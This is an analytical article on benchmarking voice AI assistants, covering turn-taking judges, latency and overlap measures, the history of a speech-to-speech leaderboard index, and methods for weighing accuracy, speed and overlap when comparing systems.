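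eesel AI's *GPT-Live review* adds the average scores that raters gave out of 7. GPT-Live-1 got 4.96 for flow and 5.19 for pleasantness, and the mini version got 4.33 and 4.47. These are decent marks rather than excellent ones, and they are a useful corrective to the percentage, because a preference shows only which of two conversations was better. A third option, a human receptionist on the same kind of call, would show how far the better one still has to go.

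### Models trained to judge timing

Live comparisons are too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a system, so several groups have trained models to judge timing as people would. These models have to learn from recordings in which people demonstrate good timing or identify it.

In *Talking Turns*, Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained their judge on 2,000 conversations from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between people, and tested it on another 138. The judge listens to the last 30 seconds of a call and predicts whether, in the next 40 milliseconds, the speaker will continue, the listener will give a backchannel, the turn will change, someone will interrupt, or nobody will speak. Because it learns from what people did in these calls, no one had to label good and bad timing by hand.

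To grade an assistant, the judge compares two of these predictions at the moment when a decision is due. When the user pauses, for example, it endorses taking the turn if

P(turn change) − P(continuation) > threshold

and otherwise endorses waiting. The assistant scores well if its decisions match. Arora and colleagues chose the threshold that agreed best with people's decisions in a separate set of Switchboard calls.

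The predictions are good by the usual measure, the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the judge gives a higher probability to a moment when the event happened than to one when it didn't, so random guessing would score 50%. The average across the five events was 92.0% on Switchboard, 91.5% on recordings of people playing a game together and 91.0% on Fisher, another collection of conversations. The lowest scores were 81.6% for turn changes in the games and 83.3% for backchannels in Fisher.

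Agreement with individual human decisions is lower, above 60% on most measures but below 80% on many. On balanced tests, where guessing would be right half the time, the judge was right 78.6% of the time about turn changes and 75.1% about backchannels, but only 65.6% about whether an interruption would succeed in taking the turn.

Both sets of figures can be true because backchannels are rare. In Switchboard, listeners began one at 0.30% of the moments when they could have. Suppose a judge catches 80% of backchannels and wrongly expects one at 18% of other moments, which is consistent with an area under the ROC curve of about 89%. Out of 10,000 moments, it would flag 24 real backchannels and nearly 1,800 other moments. A different listener might have said "mm-hmm" at many of those other moments, so 100% agreement isn't a realistic goal. But a single verdict from such a judge is still weak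 evidence, and only averages over many moments are worth reporting.

Eleven participants talked to Moshi and to a cascaded system made of small open-source models, for about four hours each. Moshi interrupted at 0.5% of the available moments, close to the 0.4% for people. But the judge agreed with far fewer of Moshi's interruptions than of people's, because Moshi's came at points where people rarely break in. When the user interrupted, Moshi gave up the turn 17.4% of the time, compared with just over 60% for people.

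Arora and colleagues say that the cascaded system took the turn too readily, at 37.1% of the user's pauses, against 15.9% for people in Switchboard. But in their other human recordings the rate was 32.9%, close to the cascaded system's and almost identical to Moshi's 32.7%. Whether a system seems too eager therefore depends on which conversations the judge was trained on. Most of the participants were also the researchers and their colleagues, who may talk to an assistant differently from customers.

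A judge that assesses only timing can approve nonsense spoken at the right moment. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* and train a judge to assess both content and timing. It writes an analysis of each, then gives a score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. They call it a reward model because they intend its score to be used in training full-duplex systems, though they haven't yet done this.

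Chen and colleagues trained the judge on 6,361 synthetic conversations, about 146 hours, into which they had inserted faults such as ignored interruptions and overlong gaps. They added 100 real conversations between people and 289 between people and assistants, which experts had labelled. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels.

| Test conversations | Number | Chen and colleagues' judge | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
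|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, like the training data | 273 | 98.5% | 56.0% | 74.7% |
| Synthetic, from other sources | 233 | 96.1% | 57.1% | 67.8% |
| Between people | 53 | 86.8% | 92.5% | 66.0% |
| Between people and assistants | 44 | 77.3% | 68.2% | 61.4% |

The last row is the relevant one for testing assistants, but it is also the least certain. The new judge was right on 34 of the 44 conversations (95% interval about 63% to 87%), and GPT-4o was right on 30.

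GPT-4o outscored the new judge on conversations between people, but it tends to label conversations acceptable, which produces a high score on a set where most of them are. On macro-F1, which gives acceptable and faulty conversations equal weight, the new judge is slightly ahead, at 0.69 against 0.65. In one example, GPT-4o described an exchange as smooth even though the assistant had interrupted the user too early.

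Without the small number of real conversations, the judge's accuracy on conversations with assistants fell from 77.3% to 56.8%, while its accuracy on synthetic ones barely changed. An evaluator who buys or builds a timing judge should therefore ignore its results on synthetic speech and check it on a few hundred labelled calls of the kind it will grade. Using the judge as a training reward is riskier than using it to measure, because training would push the assistant towards whatever the judge wrongly approves.

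Those labelled calls also make it possible to correct the judge's totals. If the judge catches a known share of bad calls (its sensitivity) and passes a known share of good ones (its specificity), then

true share of bad calls = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 80% of bad calls and passes 80% of good ones, a system with 30% of its calls flagged has about 17% bad calls, and one with 24% flagged has about 7%. The judge's errors reduced the apparent gap between the systems from about ten points to six. This correction fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different systems, which is likely if it was trained on conversations with only one of them. The labelled calls should therefore come from every system in the comparison.

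## Why rankings leave out timing and overlap

Recorded clips, simulated callers and live calls can all show how well an assistant handles delay and overlap, but most published scores for voice models come from tests that measure other things. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that most speech benchmarks covered single replies or strict turn-taking. Modi, Mahajan and colleagues still described spoken-dialogue benchmarks as largely turn-based in *EchoChain* (2026). In a turn-based test, nobody speaks during the assistant's answer, so the test can't show how the assistant handles interruptions.

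Evaluators have several possible reasons for leaving timing out. Some are sound, though most justify less than the practice they are supposed to explain.

### Text tests read aloud

Many speech benchmarks began as text benchmarks. Big Bench Audio is a spoken version of part of Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems for text models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024), a speech recogniser transcribes the model's spoken answer, and a language model compares the transcript with the official answer and marks it correct or incorrect.

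Timing is lost when the recogniser turns speech into text. Suppose a question lists 18 pieces of fruit and asks for the total. A model that says "eighteen" after half a second gets the same mark as one that says it after nine seconds. StepAudio 3 Realtime has the second-highest score of 45 models, 99.7%, although it takes 8.83 seconds on average to start speaking.

Until March 2026, Artificial Analysis also excluded questions from a model's score when an error left them unanswered. A model with 800 right answers, 50 wrong ones and 150 missing would have scored 94.1% under that rule, compared with 80% under the current one. In May the company made the judge better at finding the right final answer in a long response that discusses wrong ones first. This grades the reasoning more fairly, but a caller would have to listen to the whole response, and a model that answers in one word earns no extra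 credit.

Other tests also come from text evaluation. VoiceBench, a collection of tests for voice assistants, includes a spoken version of IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) lists accuracy and a model judge's verdict as its measures, and a grader can produce both from a transcript. Audio MultiChallenge adapts a text test of longer conversations but grades only one reply, so it can't measure how well the assistant and the user take turns.

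Reading text questions aloud is useful because the tester can keep the question the same and change only the medium. In December 2024, GPT-4o answered 92% of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly in text, while its speech-to-speech version answered 66%. With written questions and spoken answers, the score was 74%, so both listening and speaking lowered it. A cascaded system built around GPT-4o did almost as well as GPT-4o in text, and Artificial Analysis recommended that design where accuracy is critical. But the scores did not measure the delay added by the design's chain of three models.

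Testers grade the words because of the test's purpose, but they can also measure response time. Artificial Analysis already does, and publishes time to first audio in a separate column.

### Text and voice in one table

When text and voice models answer the same questions, it is natural to put them in one table, but that table can include only measures that apply to both. This excludes interrupt rate, which text models don't have. In τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing task completion across text and voice, then reporting responsiveness, interruptions and selectivity in a second table for the voice models alone. A second table is easy to add, so the need for shared columns is a weak reason to omit these measures altogether.

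Speed figures for text and speech are better kept separate because output speed affects the two differently. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* charts text models' output tokens per second beside intelligence and cost. A text model that writes twice as fast finishes its answer in half the time. In speech, the listener hears the answer at the speed of the voice, perhaps 150 words a minute, so any model that can keep ahead of the voice finishes at about the same moment. The delay that matters to the caller is the silence before the first useful words, which tokens per second doesn't measure.

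### Speed that belongs to the service

A model's latency depends partly on the computers that run it. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* says that delivering GPT-Live at scale required a new architecture designed for low latency, and that the company spent six months reworking how it runs the model. Agora, a company that sells real-time audio services, timed GPT-Live and two older ChatGPT voice modes using recordings with each speaker on a separate track. Its figures include delays from the app, network, servers and playback. This total is what a user experiences, but a tester in another country or with another phone would measure a different delay.

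Different testers publish conflicting figures for the same model, as they did for GPT-Realtime-1.5. But a ranking normally comes from one tester with one setup, so it matters more whether that tester's figures stay the same over time. The table compares the times to first audio that Artificial Analysis published in June with those on its current leaderboard.

| Model | June 2026 | Current |
|---|---|---|
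| Deepslate Opal | 0.44 s | 0.44 s |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.82 s | 0.81 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 2.33 s | 1.14 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 2.98 s | 2.99 s |

Three of the four figures are almost identical, although Artificial Analysis may not have fully remeasured them. The fourth halved by late August, and the company doesn't give a cause. If latency had counted in the ranking, GPT-Realtime-2 would have gained points without a new version of the model. The gain would be correct if OpenAI had made the service faster for customers, but misleading if the tester had changed a setting. A dated record of the settings would distinguish the two cases.

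Models that anyone can download are harder to rank because their speed depends on the hardware the tester rents. The leaderboard has no time to first audio for Moshi, PersonaPlex or Freeze-Omni. It lists 0.04 seconds for Raon SpeechChat, which is too short for a model to hear a question end and work out a reply. More likely, the model started early or the timing began at an unusual point. Raon SpeechChat answers 57.5% of the reasoning questions correctly, and a ranking that simply rewarded low latency would give it full marks for speed.

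These are fair reasons to be careful with a latency score, but they hardly apply to overlap. A slow connection delays an assistant's reaction to a cough but has little effect on whether it mistakes the cough for an interruption. An evaluator could therefore leave latency out of a ranking for these reasons and still include how assistants handle pauses, interruptions and backchannels.

### The cost of live tests

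Lin and colleagues could download only two of the full-duplex systems they considered, Moshi and Freeze-Omni. The others, such as Gemini Live and GPT-4o Realtime, were available only as live services. They say this makes results hard to reproduce and compare. If a provider changes or withdraws a service, nobody can rerun the test on the same version. Lin and colleagues also consider human evaluation the gold standard for judging behaviour in context, but too slow to use at scale.

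Cost is less of an obstacle, at least for tests with recorded audio. If each of the 499 clips in Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5 takes half a minute, including the reply, one run uses a little over four hours of audio. The most expensive model on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard costs $11.44 per hour of input audio, so the run would cost roughly $50.

Tests with simulated callers take much more time. In version 2.0 of τ-Voice, Artificial Analysis runs 150 tasks three times each and allows up to 40 minutes per call, or up to 300 hours for one model. The company also pays people to make the calls in its arena. Cost may explain why a small university group grades finished replies, but it doesn't explain well why an index would include τ-Voice and paid callers and leave out a cheap set of clips.

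### Votes on content alone

In a blind text comparison, people type a question, read answers from two unidentified models and vote for one. Speed could help or hurt an answer. Some people may prefer the one that appears first, but Tan and colleagues found that people rated text as less thoughtful when it arrived after 2 seconds than after 9. An organiser who wants votes about content alone can reasonably leave out timing by holding back the quicker answer until both are ready, or by displaying both at the same pace.

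The top models' ratings are close enough for response speed to affect their order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the ratings on Arena, a widely used leaderboard based on users' votes. In March 2026, the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other, with Anthropic at 1,503 and OpenAI at 1,481. A 22-point lead means that about 53% of voters prefer the leader, so speed could reverse the order by changing between three and four votes in a hundred. An arena's rules should therefore state whether voters can see which model is quicker. If they can, its ratings combine content and speed in unknown proportions.

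A tester can hide which of two texts arrived first without changing either text, but delaying a spoken reply changes the conversation, because the caller may start talking again or wonder whether the line is dead. Artificial Analysis runs each voice-agent platform in its arena with the vendor's default or requested settings and changes only what the arena needs, so callers experience the timing the vendor chose. A ranking of voice models by their words alone would still be useful for some purposes, but its title should make the restriction clear.

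### Scores near the ceiling

A test can't rank the leading systems if they all get nearly full marks. Stanford HAI reports that evaluations their designers expected to last for years now saturate within months. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that many established voice benchmarks are approaching saturation.

Conversational dynamics, Artificial Analysis's score for pauses, turn endings, interruptions and backchannels, fits this description. The table covers the ten highest-ranked systems on the company's Speech to Speech Index that have a conversational dynamics score. The last column shows how many index points separate the best and worst of the ten if the component has a weight of one quarter.

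| Component | Lowest to highest of the ten | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice | 30.1 to 75.0 | 11.2 points |
| Live preference, as a score out of 100 | 56.3 to 82.0 | 6.4 points |
| Big Bench Audio | 89.0 to 99.2 | 2.6 points |
| Task success with people | 86.0 to 94.8 | 2.2 points |
| Conversational dynamics | 91.9 to 98.4 | 1.6 points |

Conversational dynamics separates these systems the least, but Big Bench Audio and task success separate them only slightly better, and both count towards the index. Saturation would be a reason to replace all three with harder tests.

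The range is also narrow because Artificial Analysis left out clips of remarks to other people and of background speech. Including them would probably have spread the scores out again.

### The history of the Speech to Speech Index

The Speech to Speech Index is a useful specific case because Artificial Analysis included turn-taking in it, then removed it two months later. Artificial Analysis's version history gives the weights up to August. *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, its newer Japanese edition of the same methodology, adds the December version.

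| Version | Period (2026) | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Conversational dynamics | Live preference | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June to August | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | none | none |
| 1.1 | August | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | none |
| 2.0 | August to December | 25% | 25% | none | 25% | 25% |
| 2.1 | since December | 25% | 25% | none | 25% | 25% |

Version 2.1 replaced the first version of τ-Voice with the second and recalculated the arena results, but it did not bring back conversational dynamics. The index has never included time to first audio, although Artificial Analysis has reported it alongside the index since the launch.

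In June, the conversational dynamics score determined first place. The table shows the four leaders at launch. The announcement doesn't give Grok's conversational dynamics score, but it can be calculated from the other two scores and the average.

| Model | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice | Conversational dynamics | Index | Average without conversational dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 96.6% | 39.8% | 95.3% | 77.2 | 68.2 |
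| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | 97.1% | 52.1% | about 78% | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 81.4% | 38.8% | 95.7% | 72.0 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% | 37.7% | 74.3% | 69.5 | 67.2 |

If the ranking had excluded conversational dynamics, Grok would have led by more than six points, and GPT-Realtime-1.5 would have fallen from third to last of the four. Artificial Analysis said the leading models differed mainly in conversational dynamics and τ-Voice, while the top reasoning scores were tightly clustered.

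By December it mattered much less. If conversational dynamics replaced task success in the current index, the top six of the 20 systems with both scores would keep their order. The biggest change would be Eleven Realtime v1 Mini's climb from 15th to 9th. It scores 95.8% on conversational dynamics but completed only 59.9% of the tasks that people gave it, so most companies would probably agree with its current rank.

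Artificial Analysis has not published a reason for replacing conversational dynamics with task success. The version history records only the replacement. The Speech Agent Arena announcement from the same month describes the arena as closer to real-world use than existing benchmarks but doesn't mention the index.

The company does give reasons when it changes some of its other indices. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a science test, from its main index of text models because models had saturated it. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) cited high saturation as the reason for dropping WildGuardTest from its Decision Index. Saturation seems a weaker explanation here, because the company kept reasoning, the component it had described as tightly clustered in June.

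### What live votes still capture

Task success, the replacement, doesn't measure timing. An assistant that interrupts the caller five times and then makes the correct booking passes.

Timing now affects the index only through the arena votes. The index converts a system's Elo rating into the share of people who would be expected to prefer it to an opponent rated 800:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

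In October, Grok Voice 3.0 had a rating of 1,070, which gives an Arena Score of 82.6. SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) reports an index of 86.9, which is the average of this score, 98.5 for Big Bench Audio, 71.6 for τ-Voice and 94.8 for task success.

The formula also shows how much an assistant can gain from better timing. If a developer removes a delay and 55% of people prefer the faster version, the system gains 35 Elo points. For a system rated 1,000, that raises the Arena Score from 76.0 to 79.5 and the index by 0.9 points, roughly the current gap between third and fourth place.

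Random variation in the votes can easily hide a gain of that size. Artificial Analysis publishes a system's results once it has at least 100 comparisons and a rating with a margin of error of 75 points or less. At that limit, variation in the votes alone could make the index of a system rated 1,000 about two points too high or too low.

The index also uses the rating a system had when it first qualified for publication. If a provider later speeds up its service, the index won't reflect callers' reactions to the change until the company recalculates the ratings, as it did in December.

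Live votes, which outlasted the conversational dynamics test, also rank systems differently from it. Across the 20 systems with both scores, the correlation between conversational dynamics and arena preference is −0.48. This is mostly due to the two settings of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which people like even though they score below 75% on conversational dynamics. Without them the correlation is 0.13, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from the clips about which system people prefer. Either those four behaviours matter less to callers than other qualities, or they rarely come up in the arena's short errands.

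### A separate column

There is a serious case for keeping timing out of the main score. A weight of one quarter implies that ten points on handling pauses are worth exactly ten points on completing tasks, and no evidence supports that. PersonaPlex scores 91.0% on conversational dynamics and 19.1% on reasoning. A model that was mediocre at both could have the same 55% average, but a developer would use the two models quite differently. Reporting the scores in two columns preserves this difference. According to the leaderboard's notes, a model may excel at one and not the other, and Hugging Face finds that the race for a single best voice model is giving way to specialised models.

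Artificial Analysis charts intelligence, speed and cost separately for text models, and leaving time to first audio out of the speech index is consistent with that practice. Separate columns also let buyers choose their own weights.

The main risk is that people quote the headline number and ignore the rest. SpaceXSI's announcement leads its comparison with first place on the index, but also includes a row for Full Duplex Bench, with Grok Voice 3.0 at 97.0%, GPT-Live-1 at 94.9% and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking at 91.9%. A company benefits from including a row that it wins. One that did badly on turn-taking could now leave the row out and still quote its index score truthfully, which was harder when a low turn-taking score pulled the index down.

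Separate columns also need to be filled in to be useful. In versions 1.0 and 1.1, a model needed a conversational dynamics result to get an index score. Since that requirement ended, Phonic 1.1 and Phonic 1 have taken the top two places without that result. The leaderboard shows that both start speaking in 0.8 seconds or less, but it has no result for whether they talk over callers who pause.

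## Comparing systems on accuracy, speed and overlap together

Separate scores for accuracy, speed and overlap show more than a single combined score, but someone choosing an assistant still has to weigh them against each other. The results Thinking Machines Lab published in May 2026 make a good worked example because they cover all three measures for seven configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting.

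In the table, accuracy is the share of Big Bench Audio questions answered correctly, and overlap is the average on Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5. Response latency comes from the conversational clips of v1.0. Ranks are in brackets.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Overlap | Response latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's model | 96.5% (3) | 77.8 (1) | 0.40 s (1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 71.3% (7) | 54.3 (2) | 0.57 s (2) |
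| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 81.4% (4) | 48.3 (3) | 0.59 s (3) |
| GPT-Realtime-2, extra high | 96.6% (1=) | 47.8 (4) | 1.63 s (6) |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 71.8% (6) | 46.8 (5) | 1.18 s (5) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% (1=) | 45.5 (6) | 0.94 s (4) |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 73.0% (5) | 39.0 (7) | 2.14 s (7) |

The systems rank differently in each column. Gemini at its minimal setting is last on accuracy and second on everything else, while at its high setting it shares first place on accuracy and is sixth on overlap. The systems in third to sixth place on overlap differ by at most 2.8 points, too little to tell them apart on 499 clips.

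### Dropping the systems that lose everywhere

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A buyer who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose the dominated system, however they rank the measures.

Among the six rivals to Thinking Machines Lab's model, GPT-Realtime-1.5 beats Qwen and GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal reasoning on accuracy, latency and overlap. It leads GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal reasoning by 9.6 points on accuracy and 1.5 on overlap, and answers in half the time. Among the remaining four rivals, including GPT-Realtime-1.5, none matches or beats another on all three measures. Gemini minimal has the best overlap score and latency of the six, and the two high-reasoning configurations share the best accuracy. GPT-Realtime-1.5 isn't best on any measure, but it is more accurate than Gemini minimal, and it is faster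 than the two high-reasoning configurations, with slightly better overlap scores.

Applied strictly, the rule gives too much importance to tiny differences. Thinking Machines Lab's model fails to dominate the two most accurate rivals because of a 0.1-point difference in accuracy, or one question in 1,000. An evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance how small a difference counts as a tie. If the limits are one point for accuracy, five points for overlap and 0.1 seconds for latency, Thinking Machines Lab's model dominates all six rivals. Among the rivals, Gemini high now dominates GPT-Realtime-2 at extra high, because the two tie on accuracy and overlap and Gemini answers 0.69 seconds sooner. That leaves three rivals that no other rival dominates.

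Whether one system dominates another can depend on the accuracy test. Thinking Machines Lab used Audio MultiChallenge, the test of longer conversations, in its chart of intelligence against interactivity. On that test, GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal reasoning scores 37.6% and GPT-Realtime-1.5 scores 34.7%, so GPT-Realtime-1.5 no longer dominates it. An evaluator who calls a system dominated should therefore name the tests used.

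### Combining the columns into one score

Dominance can't choose among the survivors, because that depends on how much a buyer values each quality. A weighted score makes the choice explicit. Accuracy and overlap already run from 0 to 100, but latency is in seconds and needs converting. One simple conversion is

latency score = 50 × (2.2 − response latency in seconds)

with zero as the minimum. A reply after 0.2 seconds, the typical gap between people, scores 100, and each extra tenth of a second costs five points. The table gives the weighted averages when all three columns count equally, and when accuracy counts for half and the others for a quarter each.

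| Configuration | Equal weights | Half on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's model | 88.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 69.0 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 68.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, extra high | 57.6 | 67.4 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 56.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 38.3 | 47.0 |

Thinking Machines Lab's model ranks first both with equal weights and when accuracy counts for half. Among the other systems, GPT-Realtime-1.5 ranks highest with equal weights, although it leads no single column, and Gemini high ranks highest when accuracy counts for half.

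If overlap and latency share the remaining weight equally, Gemini minimal is the best rival when accuracy counts for less than about 26%, GPT-Realtime-1.5 is best from there to 40%, and Gemini high is best above 40%. A buyer who can't say whether accuracy deserves 35% or 45% has no clear winner between GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini high, and should compare them in live calls.

The result also depends on how the formula converts latency into points. With equal weights, the original formula treats a tenth of a second as worth five points of accuracy. If it were worth 2.5 points instead, Gemini high would lead the rivals even with equal weights. The data don't show which rate is right, and a report should state the rate in words so that readers can object to it.

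A common alternative gives the best system in each column 100 and the worst 0. This makes the comparison between two systems depend on which others are in the table. Suppose accuracy counts for 20% and overlap and latency for 40% each. Among the six rivals, Gemini minimal beats Gemini high by 80.0 to 67.6. When Thinking Machines Lab's model is added, Gemini high leads by 54.3 to 51.9, although neither Gemini configuration has changed. That model's overlap score of 77.8 stretches the overlap scale so much that Gemini minimal's advantage there shrinks. A scale with fixed ends avoids the problem.

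### Rows that mix different tests

The top row is the weakest part of the table. Thinking Machines Lab's model scored 96.5% on accuracy with its background model switched on and 75.7% with the voice model alone. But the 0.40-second latency is only for the voice model's replies to conversational clips, which don't need the background model. The lab doesn't publish how long callers wait for the background model's answer.

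An honest table would split the row in two:

| Set-up | Accuracy | Overlap | Response latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice model alone | 75.7% | 77.8 | 0.40 s |
| With the background model | 96.5% | not published | not published |

On its own, the voice model ranks fourth on accuracy and no longer dominates GPT-Realtime-1.5. It still has the highest weighted score, at 81.2 with equal weights and 79.8 with half the weight on accuracy. Gemini high overtakes it only when accuracy gets more than about 59% of the weight. The lab's claim to combine intelligence and responsiveness therefore still holds for many buyers after the correction, but with a smaller lead. The voice model's 43.4% on Audio MultiChallenge is stronger evidence for the claim because it involves no background model. Only GPT-Realtime-2 at extra high scored better, with 48.5%.

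The rivals' rows also combine results from different sources. Thinking Machines Lab measured their overlap and latency but took their accuracy from Artificial Analysis. The accuracy listed for GPT-Realtime-2 at extra high was measured at high, the next setting down. Gemini high took about three seconds to start answering the questions on which it scored 96.6%, not the 0.94 seconds listed in the table.

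The ranking changes if an evaluator replaces the latency column with current times from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which were measured on the same questions as the accuracy scores. With half the weight on accuracy, Gemini high drops from first of the six rivals to fifth, and GPT-Realtime-2 moves into first with the leaderboard's time of 1.14 seconds for its high setting. Neither latency column is wrong, but a company whose callers ask hard questions should use the one measured on hard questions.

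The lab that developed one of the seven systems also ran the overlap and latency tests on all of them. Another of its results allows a partial check. On Full-Duplex-Bench-v3, the lab reports that GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 55% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 48%. Lin and colleagues, who built that test, got 60% and 54%. The test has only 100 recordings, so chance could explain gaps of five or six points, but both rivals scored lower when the lab tested them. The lab's own system scored 68% with the background model on, and would still lead both rivals if Lin and colleagues' figures were used for them.

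The lab's model answers 0.17 seconds sooner than Gemini minimal, a gap that a difference in distance to the server could explain. Its 23.5-point lead on overlap is far too large to explain that way. An independent test would still be useful, but Artificial Analysis doesn't list the model.

### Checking the columns against callers' preferences

Artificial Analysis' own columns for accuracy, conversational dynamics and time to first audio nearly reverse the dominance results from Thinking Machines Lab's table. GPT-Realtime-1.5 dominates Gemini minimal, and GPT-Realtime-2 at its high setting dominates Gemini high. GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal reasoning, which is dominated in Thinking Machines Lab's table, is not dominated here because it scores 96.1% on conversational dynamics. The results differ mainly because Artificial Analysis leaves out two overlap scenarios and measures speed on harder questions.

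Live votes are one way to judge which table is closer to callers' experience. In September, the Artificial Analysis arena ranked the six rivals in this order, from most to least liked: Gemini minimal, Gemini high, GPT-Realtime-1.5, GPT-Realtime-2 high (standing in for extra high), GPT-Realtime-2 minimal and Qwen. The bottom two are the configurations that are dominated in Thinking Machines Lab's table, while the top two are the ones dominated in Artificial Analysis' columns.

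Ranking the six configurations by the lab's latency measurements alone nearly reproduces the voters' order, with only two pairs of adjacent configurations swapped. Accuracy matches that order much less well, since Gemini minimal is the least accurate of the six and the best liked. Six configurations are too few to prove that speed drives preference, but a buyer with no live results of their own would have done better to rely on the short conversational clips than on the reasoning puzzles.

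Results also go out of date. Artificial Analysis now gives Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus 98.7% on Big Bench Audio, up from 73.0% in the May table, and its leaderboard includes no explanation for the change. With the new score, Qwen would be the most accurate of the seven systems. It would still be last on overlap and latency, but no system would dominate it, so an evaluator who removed it from consideration in May would have to put it back.

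### First on the index, seventh with callers

A weighted score can hide a weakness in one component, as it does for Phonic 1, a speech-to-speech model for business calls. In November, Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, ranked Phonic 1 at its high setting first on the Speech to Speech Index, with 87.1 points to 86.9 for Grok Voice 3.0. But Phonic 1's live preference rating of 1,012 was only seventh among the 23 speech-to-speech models that had one. The ratings imply that, compared with Phonic 1, about 57% of people would prefer Grok and 61% would prefer Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting.

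Phonic 1 finished ahead of Grok on the index, which weights four components equally. It completed 79.9% of τ-Voice's tasks against Grok's 71.6%, which gave it a lead of about 2.1 index points. Grok scored higher on preference, by about 1.3 points, and on task success with people, by about 0.6, and the two models were almost level on reasoning. If preference had counted for 28% of the index instead of 25%, with the rest shared equally among the other three components, Grok would have been first.

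Both rankings are reasonable. A company with complicated refund rules could sensibly choose Phonic 1 for its τ-Voice score, while a hotel that wants callers to enjoy a short booking might prefer Grok or Gemini. But neither company can tell from "ranked first" alone which strength produced the rank.

Phonic advertises its first place on its home page but doesn't mention the preference rating. It also says that its model responds in 600 milliseconds while other agents take a second or more. Artificial Analysis measured 0.61 seconds for Phonic 1, which supports the first figure, but it also lists two other systems at under a second, Grok Voice 3.0 at 0.81 and Eleven Realtime v1 Max at 0.57. Phonic also claims to handle interruptions better than GPT-Live, but the leaderboard still has no score for interruption handling.

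Phonic's newer model, Phonic 1.1, has since narrowed the gap. It now leads the index with 90.1 and ranks fifth of 25 on preference, while Phonic 1 ranks second on the index and sixth on preference.

Speed alone is an equally misleading measure. Google launched Gemini 4 Live on 2 December, and Levytam (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live With Faster Voice Responses and Live Translation* that it starts speaking in 0.39 seconds in Google's tests. Artificial Analysis reports the same figure, but its callers rank the model only 16th of 25.

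### Columns, minimum thresholds or a weighted score

Evaluators who publish for many readers should lead with separate columns, because they don't know what each reader needs. Sesame did this with TurnBench, and Voice AI Space's *Voice AI This Week* (2026) reports that Sesame also published the dataset. LiveKit adds a recommendation to its columns, picking the text model Gemma 4 31B for a hotel receptionist and citing its 82% pass rate, fastest responses and low price. Readers who disagree can still use the columns.

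A buyer can also set minimum thresholds. Suppose a clinic needs at least 80% accuracy and replies within one second. In Thinking Machines Lab's table, the only rival models that meet both thresholds are GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini high, and the clinic can compare those two on overlap or in live calls. Thresholds suit requirements where other strengths can't make up for a failure, such as giving the correct dose.

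Thresholds work badly when a small miss matters little. If the clinic had chosen 0.9 seconds, Gemini high would have failed by 0.04 seconds. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* says that real-time conversation benefits from latency below 500 milliseconds, but a threshold set there would rule out all six rivals.

On the current leaderboard, three systems score at least 90% on both reasoning and conversational dynamics and start speaking within a second: Grok Voice 3.0, Eleven Realtime v1 Max and Gemini 4 Live. Grok does best of the three with live callers. The one-second limit excludes Gemini 3.8 Live, which takes 1.18 seconds but matches Grok on preference and on tasks completed with people, and costs $0.84 per hour of input audio against Grok's $4.80. Buyers should therefore look at systems that narrowly miss a threshold before discarding them. They should also treat a missing score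 as unknown, not as a failure. Both Phonic models lack a conversational dynamics score but would meet the other two requirements, so a short overlap test of them could be worthwhile.

The comparison can also include price. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Gemini high at $1.75, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 at $3.00 and GPT-Realtime-2 high at $4.14. Their index scores rose in the same order, so none of the three was both cheaper and higher-scoring than another. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed more arena tasks than GPT-Realtime-2.1 high for less than half the price, $4.80 an hour against $10.75.

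A weighted score is most useful when someone has to rank many systems repeatedly, for example to check every month whether a supplier has fallen behind. The evaluator should fix the weights and the scale before seeing the results, and publish the range of weights over which the top system stays first. For a single purchase, it is usually better to apply the few thresholds that matter, drop the dominated systems and have people call the two or three that remain.

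### What others need in order to check a comparison

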